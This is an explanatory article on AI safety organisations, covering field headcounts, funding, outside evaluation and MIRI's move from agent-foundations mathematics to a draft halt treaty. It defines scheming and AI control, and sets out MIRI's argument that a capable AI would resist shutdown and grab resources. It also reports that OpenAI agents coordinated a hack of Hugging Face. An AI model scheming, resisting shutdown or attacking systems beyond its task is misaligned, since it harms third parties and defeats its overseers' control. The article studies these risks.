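# How AI safety organisations study long-horizon risks from transformative AI, and how outsiders judge their work

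## What AI safety organisations are and what they study

AI safety organisations are groups whose stated purpose includes reducing severe risks from advanced artificial intelligence. Some are independent nonprofits, some are university centres, others are teams within the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and a few belong to governments. Two of the earliest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, opened in 2000 and 2005. Most of the rest opened after 2020.

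AI safety organisations study many things that have not happened yet. Much of this work concerns *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. The definition leaves open how such a system would work and whether it would resemble a human mind. A *long-horizon risk* is a possible harm that either depends on AI systems more capable than today's or has effects that last for generations. Despite the name, the wait may be short. Staff at Coefficient Giving, the field's largest philanthropic funder, think transformative AI may arrive within a few years, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

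The worst outcomes are called *existential catastrophes*, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. A worldwide dictatorship that nobody could ever overthrow would qualify under the second part of this definition, even if it killed no one.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. It can arise because developers train a system instead of writing its aims into it line by line. In training, they adjust billions of internal numbers until the system's outputs score well on some measure of good behaviour. An aim that matches the intended one only on the training examples will score just as well, and the difference may only appear in a situation that training did not cover. Researchers call it *scheming* when a system covertly pursues an unintended aim while appearing to cooperate.

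### The scenarios

Four scenarios take up most of the field's attention.

*Loss of control* means that AI systems act against the wishes of the people responsible for them, and those people can no longer correct or stop them. The usual starting point is misalignment, in which a system has an unintended aim. If the system is capable, it would have a reason to avoid being switched off, because it could not pursue that aim while off. A smaller, related incident has already happened. OpenAI agents coordinated a hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, over several days, and the chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research helped to investigate it independently. The most important difference in the long-horizon scenario is that nobody could shut the systems down afterwards.

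*Misuse* is when a person, group or state uses an AI system that works as designed to build a weapon or attack computer networks. This literature often uses the abbreviation CBRN for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

*Concentration of power* observes that rulers have always needed other people, such as soldiers, clerks and engineers, any of whom can refuse to help. If AI systems could do all of these people's work, a small group could take power and keep it without anyone else's cooperation.

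In the last scenario, *gradual loss of human influence*, companies and governments hand one decision after another to AI systems because the systems are cheaper or better at making them. Each handover looks sensible, and the scenario involves no malicious actor or sudden catastrophe. Eventually, economies and states no longer depend on people's labour or consent, so companies and governments have less reason to respond to what people want.

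Only loss of control requires misalignment. An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly makes a seizure of power easier, if anything. So the scenario an organisation worries about largely determines whether it hires engineers or lawyers. Some funders support work on several risks. According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from the grant-making platform Manifund, the GTR AI Safety Fund, a German programme that opened in September 2026, supports work on loss of control, cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, power concentration, international agreements and AI's gradual effects on human development.

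### Who does the work

FAR.AI is a fairly typical nonprofit that does technical research and runs programmes to bring more people into the field. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* lists the nonprofit's main backers for 2025, including Coefficient Giving, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), and a fund that AI companies support through their industry body.

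CSET, part of Georgetown University in Washington, is an example of a university centre. It produces policy research for people in government. For one recent report, CSET (2026) built a machine-learning classifier and used it on US job postings from January 2010 to February 2026 to estimate how many people American employers want for designing, training and deploying AI systems. Much of these organisations' output consists of background facts like these, which somebody drafting an AI law would need. CSET also funds FAR.AI, so the types of organisation overlap.

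Some safety teams work inside the companies that build AI systems. Google DeepMind has published a safety research agenda and has a team working on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer what happens inside a trained network. Company teams have access to models that outsiders cannot see, but they depend on their employer's continuing interest. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the OpenAI staff who once focused on the safety of very advanced AI had left by August 2024.

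The UK AI Security Institute, the best known of the state institutes, tests leading models for dangerous abilities and publishes research on how to oversee them. It also funds outside research through the Alignment Project, a pooled fund of more than £27 million. Manifund lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft among the fund's backers, so the institute funds research jointly with some of the companies whose models it tests.

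The remaining type is funders. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, mainly makes grants, but its staff also decide which new organisations are needed. In September 2026 it launched Project Tailwind, a call for founders that includes a list of organisations it would like someone to start.

People move between all of these. GovAI, a nonprofit that researches AI governance, reports that people who took part in its programmes in 2025 went on to Google DeepMind, the US Senate and the UK institute.

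### Technical work and governance work

People in the field usually divide its work into two kinds. *Technical safety research* is work on AI systems themselves: making them behave as intended, understanding them and testing them. It includes interpretability and AI control, an approach that Redwood Research pioneered, in which researchers assume that a model may be scheming and design monitoring and restrictions that would work even if it were. *AI governance research* is work on the laws, institutions, standards and agreements that shape how people build and use AI. A governance researcher might draft rules for reporting accidents, or work out how two rival states could check that both were keeping to a limit on training.

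Plenty of work involves both technical research and governance. For example, building a test of whether a model can help a novice make a pathogen takes biology and machine learning. But the score matters mostly because a company has promised certain precautions above a certain level, and somebody has to decide what that level is and who checks. The problem of two rival states also involves both, since the answer may well include hardware in chips that can be used to prove what they have been computing.

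This would be a quibble about labels if people did not use the labels to count.

### How many people

The most detailed public headcount of the AI safety field is in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025), a forum post with two tables of organisations. The estimates are in full-time equivalents (FTEs), where one FTE is one person's full-time work. For 2022, McAleese had estimated about 300 FTEs in technical research and 100 in non-technical work, which includes governance, policy and advocacy. By September 2025, the estimates were about 600 and 500.

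McAleese searched for organisations, partly with an AI research tool, then estimated the number of full-time-equivalent staff (FTEs) at each one from its team page, LinkedIn presence and publications. McAleese called the result "an intuitive guess". The rows of the revised tables add up to 604 FTEs at active technical organisations and 489 at non-technical ones.

One reader of the post, a researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, pointed out that its method counts only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, so it misses academics who do the same work under another name. It also misses most Chinese groups, which is probably a large gap. Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks the subject, counted 57 Chinese papers on frontier AI safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and the groups behind such work are mostly in universities,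 according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). McAleese's technical table lists only one Chinese group, at Peking University, with 10 full-time-equivalent staff.

A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge thought that perhaps a quarter of the centre's 25 listed full-time-equivalent staff worked on anything relevant to transformative AI, and that the rest did ethics and humanities research. The member expected similar overcounting at other broad institutes.

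Some of these corrections include numbers that can be applied to the table. The Berkeley researcher put that centre at 18 technical FTEs, where the table has 10. Another reader put Google DeepMind's safety team at 40 or more, where the table has 30. Using 40 for DeepMind, these two corrections add 18 FTEs to the technical side, bringing it to 622. Subtracting about 19 for Leverhulme brings the non-technical side to 470. The overall total barely changes, and the technical share rises from 55 to 57 per cent.

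The balance between technical and governance staff depends on how organisations are classified. McAleese counts METR and Apollo Research, nonprofits that test what AI models can do and how they behave, as technical, with 31 and 19 FTEs. The UK AI Security Institute adds another 50. But such tests are mainly used by people making decisions about release and regulation, so this work could reasonably be called governance. Reclassifying those 100 FTEs would change the split from 604 technical and 489 governance to 504 and 589, giving governance the majority.

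Six organisations appear in both tables: the UK institute, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Epoch AI, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI. MIRI is in both because it changed direction. McAleese lists its mathematical research, with 10 FTEs, as closed in 2024, and adds a new entry for MIRI under advocacy from that year, with 5 FTEs. Anthropic has a row in the technical table but not in the governance table. The reader from the Leverhulme Centre could see no reason to count Google DeepMind's governance staff but not those of its rivals.

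The growth figures are less reliable than the totals. McAleese's model assumes that each organisation has had its present size since it was founded, so it counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which cannot be right. McAleese acknowledged the problem when a reader remembered at most 30 people in the whole field in 2015, where the model had about 50. The apparent jump from 100 to 500 non-technical FTEs also partly reflects a more thorough search. In the published table, organisations founded in 2023 or later account for 195 of the 489. The other 294 belong to organisations that already existed in 2022, when the estimate for all of them together was 100. This near tripling probably reflects both real growth over three years and many omissions from the earlier count.

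No complete headcount for 2026 has appeared, and the closest estimate covers only company staff. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the people working on safety at the AI companies might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of that column, puts the figure at roughly 373 of more than 11,000 people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or 3.4 per cent, with about 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese counted only 15 technical and 10 governance full-time equivalents at OpenAI. The likely reason for the gap is that McAleese looked for teams doing safety research full-time, while a count of everyone with a safety job would also include people who filter harmful requests or write usage rules. Hiring in the six months between the two counts could hardly explain so large a difference.

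### Where the money comes from

Funding has grown much faster than headcount. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and in September 2026 it was on track to pass $1 billion for the year. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research under Geoffrey Irving. Redwood Research is to get more than $70 million over two years. McAleese counted 10 FTEs at Redwood in 2025, and funding on this scale suggests that count is quickly going out of date.

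Manifund has the best overview of AI safety funders as of 1 November 2026. Many of its figures are estimates, and it counts a little of the money twice because some funders give to other funders.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Whose money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1bn | Mainly Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | A large stake in OpenAI |
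| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | Major donors whom it advises |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100m | More than a dozen pooled donors |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35m | $64m | Jaan Tallinn; Moskovitz from 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Several, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about $15m | $40m | Several donors |
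| Five smaller funders | about $17m | $53m | Various |
| Sum of the rows | about $566m | about $1.85bn | |

Coefficient Giving's 2025 figure is higher here than in its own account because Manifund adds up two public grant lists, one of which covers global catastrophic risks in general. On these numbers, it supplied about 72 per cent of the money in 2025 and should supply about 54 per cent in 2026. Moskovitz's money reaches three of the rows, so there are fewer separate sources of money than rows. Coefficient Giving has been trying to broaden its donor base. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports directing over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, though that sum covers all its causes, including global health. Critics of the field have long objected to how few people fund it.

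More of the newer money comes from AI companies' own success. The OpenAI Foundation is a clear example. By November 2026 it had not published a list of grants from its AI resilience programme, which covers model safety. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, puts the next wave of giving at $40 billion a year and says it depends on two stock-market listings. If that money arrives, people whose job is to warn about AI companies will depend on those companies' share prices for much of their income. Some funders have set rules with this in mind. Astralis takes nothing from major AI companies or their employees. When Coefficient Giving invests in AI safety companies, it donates the shares to a malaria charity by default.

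### Why outsiders find the work hard to judge

*Outside evaluation* means a judgement of an organisation's work by people who do not belong to it. This is routine for most research. For example, an engineer who predicts how often a river will flood can cite a century of gauge readings, which another engineer can check. No such record exists for transformative AI, so researchers compare it to the industrial revolution, nuclear weapons or the evolution of human intelligence, and their choice of comparison often determines their conclusion.

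Waiting for the outcome may do little to show whose forecast was better. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 10 per cent, an optimist puts it at 1 per cent, and no catastrophe happens. The pessimist gave that outcome a probability of 0.90 and the optimist 0.99. An observer who began by giving each model a 50 per cent chance of being right should now give the pessimist's model 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48 per cent, a shift of only two points after more than seventy years. A catastrophe would have been much stronger evidence, but there might have been no one left to assess it. And if people prevent a catastrophe by acting on a warning, the result looks just like a false alarm.

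The field is also short of people qualified to judge its work. MATS, which runs a training programme for safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and concluded that organisations lack senior researchers who can supervise junior ones. These senior researchers are also the best able to spot subtle mistakes in other people's papers. Because one funder supplies most of the money, a reviewer who knows the subject well has quite possibly taken a grant from the same funder as the authors, or may want one. A reviewer from outside the field is freer to criticise but may spend the review on points that specialists settled years ago.

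Outsiders can still judge this work, because a long-horizon argument usually has parts that people can check now, such as an experiment on a present-day model, a prediction for next year, a logical step or a calculation. Outsiders have examined these parts in five main ways, and in each case it matters who chose the evaluators and who paid them.

- Commissioned review. An organisation or its funder asks experts to read a report and write down their objections, sometimes with their own probabilities for each step of the argument. This can expose a weak premise quickly. The body under review often picks the reviewers.
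- Forecasting panels. Organisers put the same questions to specialists and to *superforecasters*, people with a strong measured record of accurate predictions on short-range questions, and have them argue. A panel can show how far apart informed people are and which disagreements drive the gap. Whether skill at predicting next year carries over to the year 2100 is unknown.
- Replication and model criticism. Independent researchers rerun an experiment, or take the code of a published forecast and change one assumption at a time to see which of them the conclusion depends on. Of the five this is nearest to ordinary science, and it only works when the authors have released enough to rerun.
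- Government synthesis. States appoint a panel of scientists to read the whole literature and report what the evidence supports. Such panels have breadth and some distance from any single organisation. Their reports also have to be acceptable to a great many people, which tends to blunt them.
- Social science. Sociologists, historians and political scientists study the field itself: who pays for it, how its members persuade one another, which harms it takes seriously and which it leaves to others. They can show that a community has been asking a narrow set of questions. Whether its answers to those questions are correct is a separate matter, and an argument can be sound even when the people making it have an interest in its conclusion.

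## How the Machine Intelligence Research Institute moved from mathematics to treaty proposals

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) spent most of its first two decades studying how to make superhuman AI safe. It now campaigns for governments to stop anyone from building such AI. Midway through that history, Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked a dozen experts to grade MIRI's mathematics and published their assessments.

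### Agent foundations

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's 2024 strategy update, they wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky then examined this assumption and decided it was completely wrong. By about 2003 the institute had turned to the *alignment problem*, the problem of making a very capable AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. For some years it mostly wrote for the public and built a community of people interested in existential risk. In 2013 it took its present name and made research its main activity.

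MIRI called its research agenda *agent foundations*. An agent is anything that chooses actions to reach a goal. The researchers wanted a mathematical account of how an ideal agent would reason, because they believed nobody should trust a powerful system whose reasoning they could not describe even in principle. Two of the problems they worked on are relevant here.

*Logical uncertainty* is uncertainty about statements that can be proved or disproved but that nobody has yet worked out. The 10^100th decimal digit of pi, for example, is fixed, but no existing computer could find it. A sensible person would say there is a 10 per cent chance that it is a 7. Textbook probability theory does not allow that answer, since it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 from the start. MIRI wanted to know why 10 per cent is reasonable and how such a probability should change as the reasoner does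 more calculation. An AI system would face this problem whenever it had to guess what a long program will do without running it.

*Reflective reasoning* is a system's reasoning about computations similar or identical to its own. For example, an AI system deciding whether to replace itself with an improved version has to judge whether it can trust the new version's conclusions. It could require a proof, but Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. A system that requires proof therefore cannot certify even an exact copy of itself, let alone a more capable successor. MIRI looked for ways around this limit.

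### The 2016 review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy's staff were considering a grant that would let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, but could not tell whether MIRI's research was any good. The work did not fit neatly into any academic subfield, and few people both knew the mathematics and understood why anyone would want these results.

Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for its five most noteworthy papers or results from the previous 18 months. MIRI sent three finished papers, one draft, and a result called logical induction that it had not yet written up. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with reflective reasoning. Open Philanthropy had asked MIRI to favour work by newer staff because it wanted to know what an extra hire would produce. It also wanted to avoid older work that Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write.

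Two of four technical advisers read each of the first four papers. The advisers were Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic. Open Philanthropy also commissioned reviews from eight academics, seven computer science professors and one graduate student, and kept their names private. MIRI had asked to keep the fifth result confidential, so no outsider reviewed it. Christiano and a programme officer, Daniel Dewey, heard it in person and wrote their own assessments. Dewey separately spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safe AI, much of it talking with MIRI's staff. Finally, the officers and advisers met for a day to compare impressions.

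The reviewers found most of the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". One exception was a paper by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done. Open Philanthropy compared the five items together to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers added that the student would have got much further with a supervisor. This is a harsh comparison for an institute that spent $1.65 million in 2015, though the five items were only a selection of its work, weighted towards recent hires.

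The advisers generally doubted that solving these problems would be crucial for reducing the risks. Some thought solutions would help but would be hard to reach. They agreed most strongly that agent foundations was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 rather than the larger option of $1.5 million a year, probably for two years. The review had settled so little that Open Philanthropy's officers said they could have defended any annual figure from zero to $1.5 million. They gave something because they doubted their own verdict. MIRI had worked on the problem for years when hardly anyone else did, and Christiano, who had thought about it longest of the four advisers, was also the most optimistic about MIRI. The officers credited MIRI with describing the alignment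 problem in depth as early as 2001, and they wanted more researchers in the field and a wider range of approaches. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the time its staff had put into the review.

They also believed that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the alignment problem, or afraid of being associated with it.

### What an unimpressed reviewer can show

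Before the reviews came in, MIRI predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress, because they would not have time for enough back-and-forth. If that is right, the review could reveal very little about MIRI's progress.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. An observer starts out thinking it 50 per cent likely that MIRI had made substantial progress. Reviewers are unimpressed 80 per cent of the time when there has been progress and 90 per cent of the time when there has not. After an unimpressed verdict, the probability of progress is

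(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

The reviewers' verdict lowers the observer's estimate by only three percentage points. If real progress left reviewers unimpressed only 30 per cent of the time, the same verdict would lower the probability of real progress to 25 per cent. The size of the change depends on how often competent outsiders fail to recognise good work of this kind, which the review could not measure.

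The success of MIRI's prediction doesn't count in its favour, because a group that had achieved nothing could have made the same prediction and been right. But it would be unfair to call the prediction an excuse, since MIRI made it in advance and unfamiliar research does sometimes look odd to outsiders. Dewey's 100 hours are better evidence than the written reviews because they supplied some of the back-and-forth that MIRI said was missing. The funder was still unconvinced of the work's value afterwards, though Christiano's relative optimism is evidence in the work's favour.

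This problem affects the judgement about relevance less, because a reader can be wrong about how deep a theorem is and still be right that nobody building an AI system will need it.

### One enthusiastic reviewer

A year later Open Philanthropy renewed the grant at $3.75 million over three years, two and a half times as much per year as the previous grant. The main reason was one very positive review of logical induction, the only result that the commissioned academics had not reviewed in 2016.

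Logical induction treats probabilities as prices in a betting market, where a ticket on a mathematical statement pays a dollar if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are computer programs that look for patterns in the prices to exploit. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader running within a reasonable time limit can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. If it kept pricing some recognisable class of statements too low, a trader could make unlimited profits by buying those tickets forever, so the algorithm has to correct the prices eventually. A probability can therefore be reasonable, in a definite sense, before anyone has a proof.

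The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher interested in AI safety whom the wider field regarded as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of similar reputation who was as excited about MIRI's work. By then it had also made more grants in the area, and it worried less that a large one would look like an endorsement. On balance, its advisers remained sceptical, but there was now a stronger case that the research had some real chance of proving extremely valuable.

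How much weight the enthusiastic 2017 review deserves depends on how many people the funder had consulted. If MIRI was right that its work was hard to appreciate, praise was more informative than indifference. On the invented numbers above, a reviewer is impressed 20 per cent of the time when there has been progress and 10 per cent when there has not, so a single enthusiastic review raises an observer's estimate of the chance of progress from 50 per cent to 67. But a funder that keeps asking will eventually find an enthusiast. With ten independent reviewers, the chance that at least one is impressed is 89 per cent if there has been progress and 65 per cent if there has not, so an observer who learns only that somebody was impressed should raise the estimate to about 58 per cent.

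### Deep learning and the end of the research programme

The advisers' 20-year period ends in 2036. Halfway through it, the leading AI systems all come from deep learning, and staff at the same funder think transformative AI may be only a few years away. The scenario in which the advisers expected agent foundations to be least useful now looks the most likely.

MIRI had already hedged in 2016 by announcing a second agenda closer to ordinary machine learning. From 2017 to 2020 its main effort was a new, engineering-heavy line of alignment research. In December 2020 Nate Soares, then its executive director, wrote that this push had "largely failed" and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue. The agent foundations team stayed the same size for a while, but the field headcount described earlier lists it as closed in 2024.

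This partly vindicates the advisers, but MIRI stopped for a different reason. The advisers had doubted that anyone would need the answers, whereas MIRI concluded that nobody, itself included, would find them in time. MIRI thinks deep learning makes a theory of safe reasoning more necessary, because developers understand a trained network less well than a program they wrote by hand. One can hold that view and still agree that the theory will not be ready by 2036.

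In a strategy update, MIRI's new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, put policy and communication ahead of research. He dated the change to 2023 and gave two reasons. First, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been more capable than some staff expected, and in a poll that autumn MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years until artificial general intelligence. Second, the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. At a forum in the US Senate, Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened by asking attendees for their probability of a doomsday scenario. Even so, Bourgon wrote that policy efforts like this "seem very unlikely to save us" but that every other plan looked worse.

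Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, dissented in a footnote. Thiergart thought research was still what MIRI did best, and that regulators and company decision-makers needed technical evidence and workable safety standards more than the public needed philosophical arguments. This view was close to Open Philanthropy's earlier worry about MIRI's distance from the mainstream.

MIRI's new position quickly became firmer, and its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) described an agreement between governments to halt frontier development "for a very long time". In its communications strategy that year, MIRI named policymakers as its main audience and made the more modest request that governments and AI companies build an "off-switch" they could later choose to use. By the end of 2024, MIRI had hired new communications and governance staff and had a book forthcoming.

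### If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about *artificial superintelligence*, meaning AI that far outperforms people at every mental task. They argue that if anyone builds it using anything like present methods and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the same case in five steps, and most of the dispute is about the third and fourth.

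1. AI will not stop at the human level. In the board game Go, programs went in about a year from never having beaten a professional to never losing to one. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and adding computing power is easier than evolving a bigger skull.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. Companies want systems that can finish long and difficult projects, and a system that does so has to keep steering towards a result when obstacles get in the way.
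3. The goals will be the wrong ones. Developers grow these systems through training and do not write their aims. The book's main comparison is with evolution, which selected human beings for passing on their genes and got creatures that invented contraception and artificial sweeteners. Those drives tracked reproduction well enough in the conditions that shaped them. They came apart from it once people had the power to change their conditions.
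4. Wrong goals would be lethal. A superintelligence would not have to hate anyone. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more energy and materials, and people might switch the system off or build a rival to it. Engineers normally learn from their failures, but here the first serious failure could leave nobody to learn from it.
5. Governments can still prevent this, if they act forcefully enough.

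Soares rejects the habit of putting a probability on each step of such an argument and multiplying them together.

The book reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list. MIRI (2025) lists endorsements from the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the economist Ben Bernanke and several former national security officials, and acknowledges that journalists were often polarised. The endorsements greatly extended the book's reach, but they are weaker evidence about its argument than the objections, some of which came from people who also take AI risk seriously.

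Clara Collier, reviewing the book in the magazine *Asterisk*, objected that it reaches the same conclusion about neural networks that Yudkowsky had reached about hand-coded AI in 2008. Yudkowsky expected little from neural networks then, and has since admitted that this was a mistake. Collier pointed out that training AI systems on human writing might make them safer, because the writing carries human values and ways of thinking. A reader commenting on *MIRI 2024 Communications Strategy* made a related point about MIRI's old parables, in which a genie grants a wish literally, with horrible results. Language models turned out to be fairly good at doing what people mean, and the reader thought MIRI should stop claiming a good record of prediction.

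The philosopher William MacAskill, who has written about the long-term future, thought that the comparison with evolution was weak and that the argument depended on a sudden jump in AI ability. He also accused Yudkowsky and Soares of conflating misalignment with catastrophic misalignment. An AI system could have somewhat wrong aims and still bargain with people, or it could fail in ways they have time to notice and correct.

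MIRI's defenders reply that their argument has always applied to any system clever enough to reshape the world, whatever its design. They add that giving such a system the right aims is harder when nobody can read its internals, and that a system trained on human writing can learn to predict what people say without acquiring their goals. They compare their forecast to a chess game against Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

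The chess comparison helps with the charge of bad predictions, because someone can be wrong about the middle of a game and right about the end. It doesn't help with MacAskill's objection, because everybody knows that Stockfish is playing against them, while it is disputed whether a trained AI system would be. So far the evidence supports a weaker claim than the book's title. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), written for the book's first anniversary, Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien pointed to that summer's incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. These incidents are good evidence that training does not reliably produce the behaviour developers want, and they count against the expectation that misbehaving systems will stay contained. They are much weaker evidence that a far more capable system would kill everyone.

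### Four futures

MIRI's technical governance team assumes the danger is real and studies what states could do about it, including how to carry out a halt. In May 2025 it published a research agenda built on four scenarios.

In the first scenario, governments build an *off switch* (the laws, institutions and monitoring needed to stop dangerous AI development on demand) and eventually use it. In the second, the United States runs a national project to reach advanced AI first and then controls what everyone else may build. The third is roughly the present arrangement, in which companies compete under light regulation. In the fourth, rival states hold each other back by threatening to sabotage any project that gets too far ahead. MIRI rated each scenario on four dangers, including "bad lock-in", in which a harmful political order becomes permanent.

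| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch and halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

The ratings are the team's own judgements of each scenario, made as if it had already come about. This favours the halt, because its greatest weakness is that it may never happen, and the table does not rate likelihood. The team does list "difficult to implement" as a drawback, and says a halt is not a complete strategy because the world would still have to work out how to resume.

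### The draft agreement

The team followed this with a full draft treaty in November 2025, and presented it the next year at an academic conference on safe and ethical AI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They think the coalition has to be worldwide, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up within six months if the United States paused alone, and somebody else might catch up within a couple of years if both countries paused.

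The limits are defined by computing power, which is practical to regulate because advanced AI needs thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The computing is measured in FLOPs, and one FLOP is a single arithmetical operation.

- Nobody could carry out a training run of more than 10^24 FLOP.
- Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need approval and monitoring.
- Smaller runs would be free of both.
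- Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility.

The upper limit is low enough to rule out a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what the treaty would allow. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

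To enforce this, states would first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues suggest tracing them through sales records, mandatory reporting, electricity use, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. Inspectors would then need continuing physical access, at least until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms that can show whether a chip is training a new model or running an old one. The United States and China could each check the other's compliance independently, since neither would trust the other's assurances.

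The draft's most contentious part is a ban on research that makes general AI systems more capable or undermines verification. A treaty that only counted chips would gradually stop working, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^22 FLOP, small enough to escape monitoring, would take a little over four years to match what 10^24 FLOP achieves today. States would police the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do such research.

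If a country openly defied the agreement, the coalition would start with diplomacy and sanctions and could then try other ways to disrupt the project. The restrictions would last until there was a proven science of alignment, potentially for decades.

### Objections to a halt

Scher and colleagues answer a long list of objections and concede several. They accept that the agreement would forgo benefits from AI, give up the American lead, and expose some secrets to inspectors. It would also give governments tools that an authoritarian could use, such as chip registers and surveillance of researchers. They reply that the present course is worse in this respect too, because one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence. That argument is persuasive only to readers who already think superintelligence is near.

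The objection with the most support inside AI companies is that a short pause might be enough, because AI systems could do the alignment research themselves. Anthropic has a team working towards automating that research. Scher and colleagues reply that AI systems may be too weak to solve the problem at first and too dangerous to rely on once they are stronger. They admit the plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

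Others worry that the draft is too lenient. If countries keep their chips, one of them could withdraw and start a large training run before anyone could stop it. Destroying the chips and the factories could set such a country back a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose the milder version so that people could keep using existing models. They concede that their scheme would be less effective if progress came to depend less on enormous training runs, and that there were early signs of this in 2025.

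Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of Redwood Research, has tentatively estimated how much a strong international agreement would reduce the risk of an AI takeover. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* gives Greenblatt's figures as 45 per cent if companies carry on with roughly today's effort, and 7 per cent under an enforced agreement with a slowdown. Greenblatt has since lowered the estimated benefit, but someone much less pessimistic than Yudkowsky could still support a treaty on such numbers. The hardest question remains whether the United States and China would ever sign. Scher and colleagues say that neither was worried enough to do so in 2025.

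### MIRI in late 2026

MIRI is richer than it has been for years. Its December 2025 fundraiser, the first since 2019, raised $3.4 million of its $6 million target. An anonymous donor then gave $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz gave $10 million, roughly tripling MIRI's reserves, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). Moskovitz also funded Open Philanthropy, whose advisers had been lukewarm about MIRI's mathematics. His gift for the new strategy is more than twice Open Philanthropy's 2016 and 2017 grants combined.

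The middle estimate for MIRI's 2026 budget was $8 million, with $3.2 million for outreach and $2.3 million for research, mostly on governance. MIRI still does a small amount of technical alignment work. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, which gives its policy research a mainstream audience that MIRI's mathematics seldom reached. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced a daily news service that also covers jobs, robots and privacy, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will go on to read about the risk of extinction.

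Some of the industry has moved closer to MIRI's position. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. In September one of its researchers, Jacob Coxon, resigned over what Coxon saw as an irresponsible race towards self-improving AI, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns, Warns of Existential AI Risks* (2026). More than a thousand AI company employees have also called for a possible slowdown.

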